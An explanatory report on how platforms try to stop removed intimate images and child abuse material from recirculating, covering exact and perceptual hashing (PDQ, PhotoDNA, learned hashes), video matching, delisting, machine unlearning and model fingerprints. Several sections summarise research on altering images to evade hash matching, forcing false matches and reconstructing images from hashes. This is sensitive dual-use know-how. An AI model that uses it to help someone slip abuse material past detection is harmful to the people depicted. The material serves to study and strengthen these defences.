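# Remedies for harmful files that keep circulating as copies after the original is removed

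## What remains after the original is removed?

When a website deletes a harmful file, anyone who saved a copy still has it and can repost it, edit it, share it privately or use it to train an AI model. The problem is most familiar from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual or nude images of an identifiable adult, real or AI-generated, made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM means images or videos depicting the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen. The same problem arises with datasets used to train AI systems and with the trained systems themselves, which also circulate as files. The main remedies are matching uploads against lists of known files, removing files from search results, erasing the influence of particular data on a trained model, and trying to recall model files already released.

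Suppose a woman's former partner posts an intimate photograph of her on a forum. She reports it, and the forum removes it within a few days. By then a second site has the same file, and a third has a cropped version with its own logo across the corner. Several people have saved the photograph to their phones. A search for her name still brings up one of the pages. A program that gathers pictures for AI training may also have collected it, but she has no way of finding out.

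For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in the United States about reporting nonconsensual intimate images to online platforms. One participant's photograph had been on Tumblr for two weeks, and people had shared and downloaded it so often that she thought the spread could not be undone. It then appeared on other sites, each with a different removal procedure, and whenever she had learned one, she found the photograph somewhere new. The sample is small and includes only people who had tried to report, so the study can show how images spread but not how often.

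### Five kinds of remainder

Deleting the original can leave behind byte-identical copies, altered copies, private copies, traces in datasets or trained models, or tools that can make new material of the same person. These categories overlap (a private copy may be identical or altered), but each raises its own difficulty.

A byte-identical copy has exactly the same bytes as the original. Someone makes one by downloading the photograph and uploading it elsewhere unchanged. Computers find such copies with an exact hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes that changes completely if any byte changes. A site can therefore search for a known photograph without keeping it. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator, treats the error rate of this comparison as negligible.

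Even a slight edit, such as a crop, a filter, a screenshot or a change of format, gives a file an entirely different exact hash, though any viewer would still recognise the picture. To find altered copies, platforms use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from how an image looks, so that similar images get similar codes. The operator chooses a match threshold, the largest difference between two perceptual hashes at which the system still counts the images as the same. The method inevitably produces some false matches and misses some copies. It also compares whole pictures and takes no account of who is in them. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. The system therefore treats a second intimate photograph of the same woman, taken from another angle in another room, as unrelated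 to the first.

Private copies sit on personal devices or in closed channels, where no platform or search engine can act on them. An exact hash might recognise such a copy at once, but nobody can run the comparison. StopNCII.org, a service that Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed so that adults can hash their own intimate images, covers only public-facing platforms. According to its *FAQ*, this is because most messaging platforms use encryption, and hash matching does not work there. Private copies still matter because any of them can become public again, as one person interviewed by Qiwei and colleagues found when removed photographs came back within about a day.

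A training dataset is a collection of files, so whoever keeps it can find a photograph and delete it. A model trained on the photograph retains a trace of it, but not as a file. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the file of weights can run and modify the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly pick out and erase the numbers that came from one training example.

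Sometimes a model's weights store a training example so closely that someone can produce a near-exact copy from them, which researchers call memorisation. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, interpret existing experiments on image models as suggesting that memorisation is uncommon and occurs mostly with pictures that appear many times in the training data. If so, an image that has spread widely is more likely to be memorised than one that appeared on a single forum for a week.

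In copyright cases so far, courts have disagreed about whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) compare a German ruling that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics with an English ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs at issue. They expect copyright law to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract.

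Tools that make new material can also remain, though they are not copies of the photograph. The usual form is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts an existing model, for example to depict one person. People share LoRAs separately from the models they modify. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants, many of them LoRAs, for generating images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Making one can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96 per cent of the 2,000 variants that the team examined closely targeted women. Only some of the descriptions point to sexual use, so the total is not a count of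 NCII generators. But it also excludes variants that people train and trade in closed groups.

*The horror and the heartbreak*, published by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet, describes how offenders collect the abuse images of a survivor it calls Olivia. They now use such collections to train LoRAs that can place her in any scene they like. AI-generated images are still a small share of what the IWF handles. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 among the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025, about 1 per cent. But a LoRA already trained on the original images would still work even if every copy of them were deleted, and the hash of a newly generated image is not on any list until somebody adds it.

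These differences explain why one remedy cannot replace another. Any remedy requires a way to recognise the material and someone able to act on it. Public copies usually meet both conditions. Private copies would be easy to recognise, but only the holder has access to them. A developer has full access to its own model, but the model contains no separate file to delete. With a LoRA, the images that need recognising do not exist until a user generates them.

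### Where a remedy can act

There are five places at which someone can intervene.

| Point of action | Who acts | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | The site or app that stores the file | Delete the file | Copies on other sites and devices |
| The moment of upload | Platforms that check new files | Stop or review a file that matches a known one | Platforms that do not check; encrypted channels |
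| The search index | The search engine | Drop the page or image from results | The page itself; other search engines |
| The model | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Retrain it, alter its weights or filter its output | Weights that others have already downloaded |
| The holder | The person with the copy, or police and courts | Delete or seize the copy | Holders whom nobody has identified |

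Some platforms check uploads against a hash list, a shared database of hashes of known harmful files. On those platforms, the person depicted does not have to report every new copy. StopNCII.org hashes the image on the person's own device. The image never leaves the device, and participating companies receive only the hash. Someone who has never had a copy, because another person took or generated the image, cannot hash it. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends that certain sites and apps use hash matching.

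Delisting removes a page or image from search results but leaves it online at its source. Google accepts requests for both real and fake sexual images, and warns that people may still reach the content through a shared link, a social media post or a different search engine. In some cases it drops the page only from searches that include the person's name. Google has also begun offering to filter further explicit results out of similar searches. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) presents this as ongoing protection. Delisting may be most of what a woman needs if her main fear is an employer searching for her name, but it does little about people who already know where to look.

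Machine unlearning changes a trained model itself so that it either behaves as if chosen data had never been used or no longer shows the knowledge that data gave it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for the first goal and judge success by comparing the result with a model retrained from scratch without the data. They consider teaching a model to refuse certain requests a different task that needs a different name. Bogen and colleagues point out that even full retraining has a limit, because generative models produce things that were not in their training data. A model trained without a given picture may therefore still produce something that resembles it.

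Changing the developer's own model does not affect the weights on other people's computers. Like the photograph, the weights circulate as copies, and anyone who holds them can modify, merge or compress them to make a derivative model. The original's exact hash does not identify the derivative. Researchers hope to solve this with a model fingerprint, a compact signature meant to identify a model and its derivatives even after modification. Mai and colleagues describe these methods as nascent. They also note that platforms can find known NCII by perceptual hash but have no equivalent for finding and taking down models specialised to depict a particular victim.

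That leaves the person holding the copy, the only one who can voluntarily delete a private copy. Whether the holder can be forced to delete it depends on the law, which is uneven. According to Mai and colleagues, possessing CSAM is a crime in England and Wales, whereas US federal law punishes distributing NCII but not possessing it. Forcing deletion also depends on knowing who the holder is. One woman told Qiwei and colleagues that her lawyer needed almost seven weeks, and lawsuits in more than one state, to learn from Instagram who was sending messages about her to people she knew.

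### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Companies and lawmakers often promise "removal" without defining it. The value of such a promise depends on which copies it covers, against whom it holds, how long it lasts and how anyone could check it.

Coverage depends partly on which services take part and partly on what counts as the same file. StopNCII.org says that its hashes work only on the platforms of participating companies, and that a cropped or filtered version of an image may need its own hash.

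The second question separates careless sharers from determined ones, because a remedy that works against most people may still fail against someone who means harm. Careless sharers forward the file as it arrived, so a simple check is often enough. Determined sharers edit the image until it no longer matches, or move to a site that does not check. Ofcom treats deliberate evasion of perceptual hashing as a separate problem from the method's ordinary errors. Filters on AI models have the same weakness, since, as Hawkins and colleagues observe, a person who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the filter out.

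Some remedies last much longer than others. StopNCII.org will keep sharing a photograph's hash with companies that join later, even if the woman has deleted the photograph from her phone, unless she withdraws the hash. If a host doesn't check uploads against such hashes, deleting a file there works only until somebody uploads it again. Changes to a model can also be reversed. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training, or just compressing the model, brought back information that it had apparently lost.

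Checking is the hardest of the four. StopNCII.org has a page where people can see whether a platform has blocked their image, and Google sends an email when it removes a result. Both confirm that a company acted on a copy it found, but no one can prove that there are no undiscovered copies. Tests of models can also be unreliable. Yoon and colleagues complain that many evaluations of unlearning count a model as having forgotten something if it fails to give the expected answer, without comparing it to a model that was never trained on the data. A model that refused every question on the subject would pass, even if everything it had learned was still in its weights.

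## How does a platform recognise a copy of a removed image?

After a platform removes the woman's photograph, it needs a way to recognise it if someone uploads it again. Keeping the photograph for comparison would mean storing what she wanted deleted, and sending it to other platforms would spread it further. Platforms therefore keep hashes instead. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) points out that hashes are also easier to share with other companies and non-profits.

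### Exact hashes

An exact hash function turns all the bytes of a file into a fixed-length code, called a hash. Two common functions are MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes, and SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes. Identical files always have the same hash, and files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so if a platform checked a billion unrelated uploads a day against a list of ten million hashes for a century, the chance of even one accidental match would be about one in 10¹⁸. An expert can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, which is one reason security engineers prefer SHA-256, but this does not help anyone hide a photograph that is already on a list.

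When a program opens a JPEG and saves it again, it recompresses the picture with its own settings. The new file looks the same but contains different bytes, so its exact hash is completely different. Ofcom calls this the avalanche effect.

People often change a file without meaning to. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test of Meta's hashing tools on Australian police data, point out that offenders sometimes add watermarks or convert files on purpose, but that the services they use to share files can make the same changes as a by-product. When software fails to recognise a known abuse image, another police officer or analyst has to look at it, which can be distressing.

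### PDQ step by step

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Meta, then called Facebook, developed to detect CSAM and made public in 2019. It reduces a picture to 256 bits by discarding most of what a viewer would hardly miss. *gopdq* (2026), an open-source version of PDQ whose documentation quotes Meta's technical paper, follows these steps:

1. The software shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, mainly to save time.
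2. It replaces the colour of each pixel with a single brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Green counts most because human eyes are most sensitive to it.
3. It blurs the result and averages it down to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, whatever the shape of the original.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keeps the 16 by 16 block of numbers that belongs to the broadest waves.
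5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The fourth step needs some explanation. Any grid of brightness values is a sum of striped and chequered patterns, some broad and some fine. If a(x, y) is the brightness in column x and row y, counting from 0, the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is, apart from a constant factor,

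c(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ a(x, y) · cos(πu(2x + 1)/128) · cos(πv(2y + 1)/128)

The number c(u, v) is large when the picture gets lighter and darker in step with that pattern. Small values of u and v correspond to broad areas of light and shade, such as a pale body against a dark sofa, and large values to fine detail, such as hair or fabric. Compression and resizing mostly damage fine detail, so PDQ leaves it out.

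Comparing with the median makes the hash even more stable. If someone brightens the photograph by multiplying every brightness value by 1.2, every c(u, v) and the median grow by the same factor, so no bit changes as long as the brightest areas don't reach the maximum and turn plain white. Turning the photograph black and white also has almost no effect on the hash, because PDQ already discards the colour. Cropping changes the hash a great deal, because the remaining picture is stretched to fill the whole grid.

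PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, and the *gopdq* documentation recommends discarding any hash that scores below 50. A photograph of a blank wall has little contrast, so tiny variations determine which numbers are above the median. Hashes of such images can match by accident.

Dalins and colleagues tested how well the PDQ hash survives a change of format. They took 225,887 images that police had classed as child exploitation material and converted each to a randomly chosen format. In about 95 per cent of cases none of the hash's 256 bits changed, and 99.96 per cent of the converted images were still close enough to count as a match. MD5 would have matched almost none of them. PDQ was slower to compute, but the software still finished most images within about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.02 for MD5.

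### How close is close enough?

Software compares two PDQ hashes by counting the positions at which their bits differ, a count called the Hamming distance. The distance is 0 for identical hashes and averages about 128 for unrelated images, because each of the 256 bits has an even chance of matching.

This smaller example uses invented 16-bit hashes and a match threshold of 2 bits, about the same proportion as 31 out of 256.

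| Image | Hash | Distance from listed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed photograph | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | – | – |
| Re-saved copy | 1011 0**1**10 11**0**0 0100 | 2 | Match |
| Unrelated photograph | **01**1**0** **1**010 **00**1**1** 010**1** | 8 | No match |

The bold digits differ from the listed hash. Re-saving pushed one number just above the median and another just below it, which flipped two bits. The unrelated photograph differs in half its bits, as expected by chance.

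Meta's technical paper leaves the threshold to the system's designer but reports good results with "30, 20, or less". Some software uses 31. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), for example, allows 31 bits when comparing frames of video. For ordinary images, thresholds of 30 and 31 are equivalent. The median splits the 256 numbers into equal halves, so each hash contains 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two hashes with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places. A distance of exactly 31 can occur only when a picture is so featureless that several of its numbers tie at the median.

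With a lower threshold, the software misses more altered copies, and with a higher one it flags more unrelated pictures. Ofcom expects platforms to choose the threshold to suit the purpose, since wrongly blocking a picture may matter more in some cases and missing a copy may matter more in others. Two platforms with the same list and software can therefore reach different decisions about the same upload.

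### PhotoDNA and learned hashes

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is an older perceptual hash than PDQ. It also starts from a small greyscale version of the picture, but then divides it into squares and records roughly how strong the edges are in each one. PDQ instead measures waves across the whole picture. Anyone can download and inspect PDQ, whereas PhotoDNA requires a licence from Microsoft. Dalins and colleagues describe PhotoDNA's use as largely limited to organisations that deal directly with child abuse material, but StopNCII.org lists it alongside PDQ for adults' photographs.

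Newer methods, called learned or deep perceptual hashes, use a neural network instead of a fixed recipe. Examples include Apple's NeuralHash and DinoHash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes DinoHash, which was designed to trace AI-generated pictures. It starts with DINOv2, a network that describes an image with 768 numbers and was trained to give similar numbers after a crop, a blur or a change of colour. DinoHash condenses these to 96 numbers that do not overlap in what they measure, then keeps only the sign of each, recorded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

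All of these methods follow the same matching rule, which Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write for learned hashes as

match if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

Here r is the reference image, q is the uploaded image, f is the hash function, s measures how similar two hashes are, and τ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. PDQ fits the rule if s is the number of bits that agree. Allowing at most 31 differing bits is the same as setting τ to 225.

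For DinoHash, Singhi and colleagues also calculate how often unrelated images should match by chance. If each of the k bits behaves like an independent coin toss, this is the probability of getting at least τ heads in k tosses. With 96 bits and τ set to 80, for instance, it is about one in 100 billion for a single pair of images. But a platform compares each upload with a whole list, and if the list holds ten million hashes, about one harmless upload in 10,000 would match something on it. Real photographs also resemble each other more than coin tosses do, so the formula gives a best case.

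Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that general-purpose neural networks such as DINOv2 capture what an image shows more than whether it is a copy, and so risk matching different photographs of the same object. A hash built on such a network might therefore recognise a second intimate photograph of the woman taken in the same room, which PDQ would not match, but it might also flag a harmless picture of her on the same sofa.

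A platform cannot compare hashes of different kinds, such as PDQ and PhotoDNA, and Ofcom knows of no way to convert a list from one kind to another. To adopt a better method, someone has to hash the original images again. StopNCII.org never has the originals, so it would have to ask everyone who had used the service to come back with the file, including those who have since deleted it.

### Why videos are harder to match

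StopNCII.org's *FAQ* names PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs but only MD5 for videos. A listed video therefore matches only a byte-for-byte copy. Trimming a second from the start, lowering the quality or converting the file is enough to prevent a match.

This can happen even if nobody is trying to avoid detection. Suppose the woman sent her partner a video through an app that compresses videos. Her phone holds the original and his holds the compressed version, so the two files have different MD5 hashes. If she hashes her file and he uploads his, participating platforms will not recognise it. Sites that re-encode videos after upload cause the same problem, since anyone who downloads the video gets a file with different bytes.

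StopNCII.org suggests that people who hash a video also hash a few screenshots of it. Those hashes can match the still image that a site shows as a preview, and any stills that people post separately. But the service warns that hashing screenshots alone may not stop somebody from sharing the video.

Better methods hash individual video frames as if they were photographs. Microsoft released one, PhotoDNA for Video, in 2018. Another is vPDQ, a video version of PDQ. Kazempourradi and colleagues set up vPDQ to take one hash per second and calculate what share of the uploaded frames have a close counterpart in the listed video. Because the score is a share of the uploaded frames, a one-minute clip from a listed ten-minute video can still score highly.

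Meta's TMK+PDQF condenses a whole video into one signature. It converts the video to 15 frames a second, computes PDQ's numbers for each frame without turning them into ones and zeros, and averages these numbers over time in two ways. The first is a plain average, which takes up one kilobyte and allows a quick comparison. If that similarity reaches 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, the software compares a second set of averages, which takes up 256 kilobytes and also reflects the order of events. The second score must also reach 0.7 for a match. When Dalins and colleagues lowered the quality of their test videos, the method still recognised every one.

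Other organisations already use such methods for shared lists. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a non-profit that helps technology companies share hashes of terrorist material, was using TMK+PDQF for videos when it published *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). Others probably prefer MD5 largely because it is cheaper and simpler. A TMK+PDQF signature is about 258 kilobytes, roughly 8,000 times the size of a 32-byte PDQ hash.

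Free software may also lead smaller platforms to use MD5. In 2022 Meta released Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, a free program for checking uploads against hash lists. Meta (2022) expected it to be especially useful to companies with fewer resources. Meta's *Goals and non-goals*, a planning document for the program's second version, promises full support for PDQ on images and MD5 on videos. It excludes vPDQ, except at very small scale, because longer videos produce longer hashes that are awkward to store and search.

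Descriptions of these tools can hide the difference. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide to using Meta's program with ROOST's moderation software, calls both PDQ and MD5 perceptual fingerprints and says known content will match reliably even after slight modification, which is a fair description of PDQ but not of MD5.

### One photograph from start to finish

Suppose the woman still has the photograph on her phone. She opens StopNCII.org and selects the file, and her browser computes the hash on the phone. Without opening an account, she receives a case number and chooses a PIN, which she will need to check or withdraw the case.

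StopNCII.org adds the hash to its list and sends it to the participating companies. A company that runs Hasher-Matcher-Actioner downloads the list and builds an index so that it does not have to compare each upload with every entry. Meta's design targets for the software are to take in new entries from outside lists within a day and to search 100 million PDQ hashes while handling 1,000 images a second, for less than ten cents per thousand images. Actual performance on a platform may differ.

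A week later, her former partner uploads a copy he has saved in another format. The platform computes the PDQ hash of his upload and finds an entry on the list that differs by only two bits. What happens next depends on the platform. One answer in the *FAQ* says that a matching image "is removed", but others describe a review in which the company first checks whether the image breaks its rules. Although Meta's program has "Actioner" in its name, its second version only finds matches and leaves the response to the platform's other systems.

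If a person reviews the match, they see only the new upload, not the original. Ofcom warns that this may make it difficult or impossible to verify the match. The reviewer can see whether the upload is an intimate image and, if it is, may infer from the match that the person in it objects. A false match is therefore easy to spot when the upload is a landscape, but much harder when it is somebody else's intimate photograph, which that person may have posted willingly.

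If the reviewer agrees that the image breaks the rules, the platform blocks or removes it. Her case page may take three to five days to show the change.

The check may miss copies that were on the platform before the hash arrived. To find them, the platform has to compare the new hash with everything it already stores. Meta lists this only as a "stretch goal" for its program, something to add if time allows. StopNCII.org therefore tells people whose images are already online to report them to the platforms first and to use the hash as protection against future uploads.

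She can withdraw the case later, but only as a whole and only with her case number and PIN, which StopNCII.org cannot recover if she loses them. Withdrawal may not stop the matching, because the companies reserve the right to keep enforcing their rules against an image once they know its hash.

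## When does matching miss a copy or flag the wrong image?

In the example above, the platform recognised the photograph because the woman's former partner had only changed its format. If he had cropped it or pasted it into a larger picture, the platform might have missed it. A platform can also miss a copy that somebody altered to avoid detection, or flag an unrelated picture whose hash happens to be close to the photograph's. The hash may also reveal something about the photograph.

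### Ordinary edits

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how often 21 image-matching methods recognise edited copies. They took 2,000 photographs from a registry of 98,985 and made 35 versions of each, using edits such as compression, crops, rotations, captions and screenshots. They set each method's threshold so that unrelated images would match about once in ten million comparisons. An edited copy counted as found only if its original was the closest match and passed the threshold.

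| Method | What it is | Edited copies found |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | Fixed recipe | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also trying mirrored and quarter-turned versions | Fixed recipe | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B | General-purpose neural network | 65.0% |
| SSCD | Network trained to recognise copies | 71.2% |
| ISC21 winner | Network that won a 2021 copy-detection contest | 75.5% |

Compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness had little effect on any of the methods, but cropping affected some far more than others. After a crop that kept about half of the picture's area, PDQ never ranked the right original first, whereas SSCD did so 98 per cent of the time. Overlays were hard for every method. When the photograph was only one part of a screenshot, the best network found the original in 18 per cent of cases and PDQ in none, because a single hash describes the whole screenshot rather than the photograph alone.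 Similarly, no method could reliably recognise a video clip playing in a small window on top of another clip.

These averages don't measure the share of real reposts that a platform would catch, because the benchmark gives every edit equal weight and most of its pictures are product photographs. PDQ would find far more than half of the copies on a platform where people mostly pass files on unchanged, and far fewer where they mostly post screenshots.

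### Deliberate alteration

Someone who wants to avoid detection can look for edits that change an image's hash greatly but its appearance only slightly. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know exactly how the hash works, from black-box attackers, who can only submit images and observe the result.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested five perceptual hashes, including PDQ, against a black-box attacker. The study concerned client-side scanning, in which a phone checks images before it encrypts and sends them. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per hash to alter an image so that it no longer matched, and only one attempt failed across all five. Their PDQ thresholds ranged from 70 to 90 bits, much looser than the 30 or so that Meta suggests, which made evasion harder. They also altered each of 100 images 50 times and found that the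 resulting hashes were far apart. Adding one altered copy to a hash list would therefore do little to catch other altered copies of the same image.

In August 2021, Apple proposed a client-side scanning system built on NeuralHash, its learned hash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could make a listed image stop matching, or an unrelated image start matching, with changes too small to notice. Apple abandoned the plan, although the main public objection was that a government could press the company to search for other material.

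Researchers disagree about how fragile the hashes are. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) reports that they resist black-box attacks if the attacker has a realistic number of tries and can't distort the image much. The number of tries probably explains much of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues let the attacker compute as many hashes as needed, which is reasonable when the software runs on the attacker's own phone. Sun and colleagues allowed only 1,500 queries per image, and black-box attacks on eight learned hashes succeeded about a fifth of the time. A platform that keeps its hash secret can impose such a limit, but PDQ is public, so attackers can compute as many PDQ hashes as they like.

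White-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the matching system works, remain very effective against undefended systems. In tests on 100 images per setting, Kazempourradi and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255 and evaded every learned method they attacked directly. Changes within the same limit evaded PDQ for 22 per cent of images, and changes of up to 8 levels did so for 97 per cent. Learned hashes are therefore more vulnerable to such attackers, although they cope better with crops.

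### How much does DualShield help?

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield, which works with existing learned hashes without retraining them. Its first part, smoothing, adds random noise to both the reference image and the upload, compares the noisy versions repeatedly, and goes with the majority result. Its second part, hardening, slightly alters an image before it is published so that later copies will be harder to push below the match threshold.

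The researchers tested eight learned hashes on photographs from two collections and on AI-generated pictures, and averaged the results over three attack strengths.

| Defence | White-box attacks that succeed | Black-box attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

With both parts in place, white-box attacks succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time at the lowest strength and 30.8 per cent of the time at the highest, which also damages the picture much more visibly.

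Most of the improvement would not be available to the woman in the example. Hardening only works if the attacker starts from the hardened version, and her former partner already has the original. Smoothing requires software to add noise to the reference image and hash it again each time, but StopNCII.org shares only the hash with participating platforms, so they have no image to add noise to. An organisation that holds the original images could use smoothing, but it would need many extra comparisons and would probably get results closer to the middle row of the table than to the last.

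### What a certificate covers

Any test of this kind covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. DualShield therefore also calculates a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size, however clever, can turn a match into a non-match. The size of the guaranteed region is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy comparisons agree on a match, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.10 and 5,000 comparisons. If all 5,000 agree, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.9986, which gives a radius of R = 0.10 × 2.993, or about 0.3. This is essentially the most that 5,000 comparisons at that noise level can certify, and seven of the eight hashes reached it on average.

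A radius of 0.3 covers only very small changes to an image. The software measures a change by taking the difference at every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A test image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 values. Within the radius, an attacker can change about 5,800 of them, less than 1 per cent, by a single level out of 255. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, each value would change by less than a tenth of a level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record.

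A crop or a rotation moves nearly everything in the picture and falls far outside the region the certificate covers. Saving the picture again as a JPEG usually falls far outside it too. The hash may still match after these edits, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Defending against attacks can also make ordinary edits harder to recognise. With DualShield, the share of edited copies that SSCD missed rose from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent, mainly because of crops and rotations.

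*CertPHash*, an earlier approach by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), trains a new hash from scratch so that its resistance to small changes can be proved. To use it, a platform would have to replace its existing hash and rebuild its list, whereas DualShield leaves the hash alone. When Sun and colleagues tested two CertPHash models, one had a certified radius of 0.297 even without DualShield, but wrongly matched about 6 per cent of unrelated pairs. The other matched every unrelated pair, which would make a certificate against misses of little use. That result may be due to the single threshold that Sun and colleagues applied to all eight hashes, and Yang and colleagues report strong results in detecting illicit content. The second model also makes DualShield's average look better because its white-box attack success rate is zero. Without it, the average would be 13.5 per cent instead of 11.8.

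### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose a platform checks a billion uploads a day and wrongly matches one harmless upload in ten million. That sounds negligible, but it produces 100 wrong matches a day. If 50 real copies arrive on the same day and the system catches them all, the share of flags that are right is

50 / (50 + 100) = 1/3

The share of flags that are correct depends as much on how rare real copies are as on the quality of the hash. With only five real copies, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

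It also matters whether an error rate is per upload or per comparison, because each upload is compared with every hash on the list. Kazempourradi and colleagues used a rate of one in ten million per comparison. With their 98,985 references, that amounts to roughly one false match for every hundred unrelated uploads, or ten million a day on a platform that receives a billion such uploads daily. For a list of ten million hashes to produce only one wrong match in ten million uploads, the rate per comparison would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Their benchmark could not measure rates below one in 100 million, so a claim of a rate that low has to rest on a platform's own records or on a formula.

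But the coin-toss formula gives only a best case. Jain and colleagues estimated how many images PDQ would wrongly flag if WhatsApp compared the 4.5 billion images its users shared each day in 2017 with a list of 100,000.

| PDQ match threshold | Images wrongly flagged per day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 70 bits | about 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 bits | about 130 million | 3% |
| 90 bits | about 1.6 billion | 36% |

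If the bits of unrelated hashes behaved like coin tosses, the 70-bit threshold would produce fewer than a hundred wrong flags a day, not a million. Platforms that follow Meta's advice use a far stricter threshold and should see far fewer wrong flags than any row of the table shows. The table shows how quickly wrong flags increase when a platform loosens the threshold to catch more altered copies.

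Loosening the threshold would not recover many of the copies that PDQ misses. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, PDQ ranked the right original first for 57.9 per cent of edited copies with no threshold, and found 49.5 per cent at the strict one. Most of the copies it missed at the strict threshold had hashes closer to some other picture than to their original. Tightening the threshold had a comparatively small effect on the learned methods. Cutting the permitted rate of false matches by a factor of ten lowered the share of copies found from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent for SSCD, and from 61.2 to 57.1 per cent for DINOv2-S, a smaller version of the network in the table above.

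Human reviewers can remove many of the wrong flags if there are few enough to check. One person could check 150 flags in a day, but a million flags would take 1,000 people, if each could check 1,000. Reviewers never see the copies that the software missed, so review cannot make up for a threshold that is too strict.

Review also matters because harmless images can match a hash list. StopNCII.org never sees the images behind its hashes, so it cannot tell if somebody has submitted the hash of a news photograph. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of client-side scanning, lists tampering with the hash list among the ways to attack such a system. An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until it matches an entry. Kazempourradi and colleagues managed this for 87 per cent of pictures against the ISC21 winner with changes of at most 4 levels per pixel value, but for only 6 per cent against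 PDQ with changes four times as large. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports unrelated images with identical NeuralHash codes or near-identical PhotoDNA codes. In all these cases, a person who looks at the upload can see that it is harmless, but a system that deletes matches automatically would remove it.

Software can do some of the checking. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the fine details of each match with the stored original. This reduced false matches from 180 to 104 among 26,820 unrelated queries, while the share of real copies found fell by less than one percentage point. Many of the remaining errors were near-copies, such as the same artwork on two different phone cases. The check needs the original image, so it would not work with a list that contains only hashes.

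### What a hash gives away

Services that collect hashes often assure people that nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States for images of people under 18, said this in its FAQ. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They trained a neural network on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes to draw each portrait from its hash. Training took about 86 hours on a 2015 graphics card. They repeated the experiment for four hash functions, including PDQ, which Take It Down uses, and PhotoDNA.

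The reconstructions were imperfect, but they often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. PhotoDNA, which has the longest hash of the four, produced the best reconstructions. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023. When they published, they had received no reply and the same claim was still on the website.

Hawkes and colleagues' reconstructed images are more striking than their measurements. When they hashed the PDQ reconstructions again with PDQ, an average of 54.8 per cent of the bits matched the original's hash. They treat each matching bit as a recovered feature of the image, but even unrelated images match on about 50 per cent of bits. A network trained only on portraits will also draw a plausible face from almost any hash. The researchers did not test intimate images or whole bodies, and they expect more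 computing power to produce closer reconstructions.

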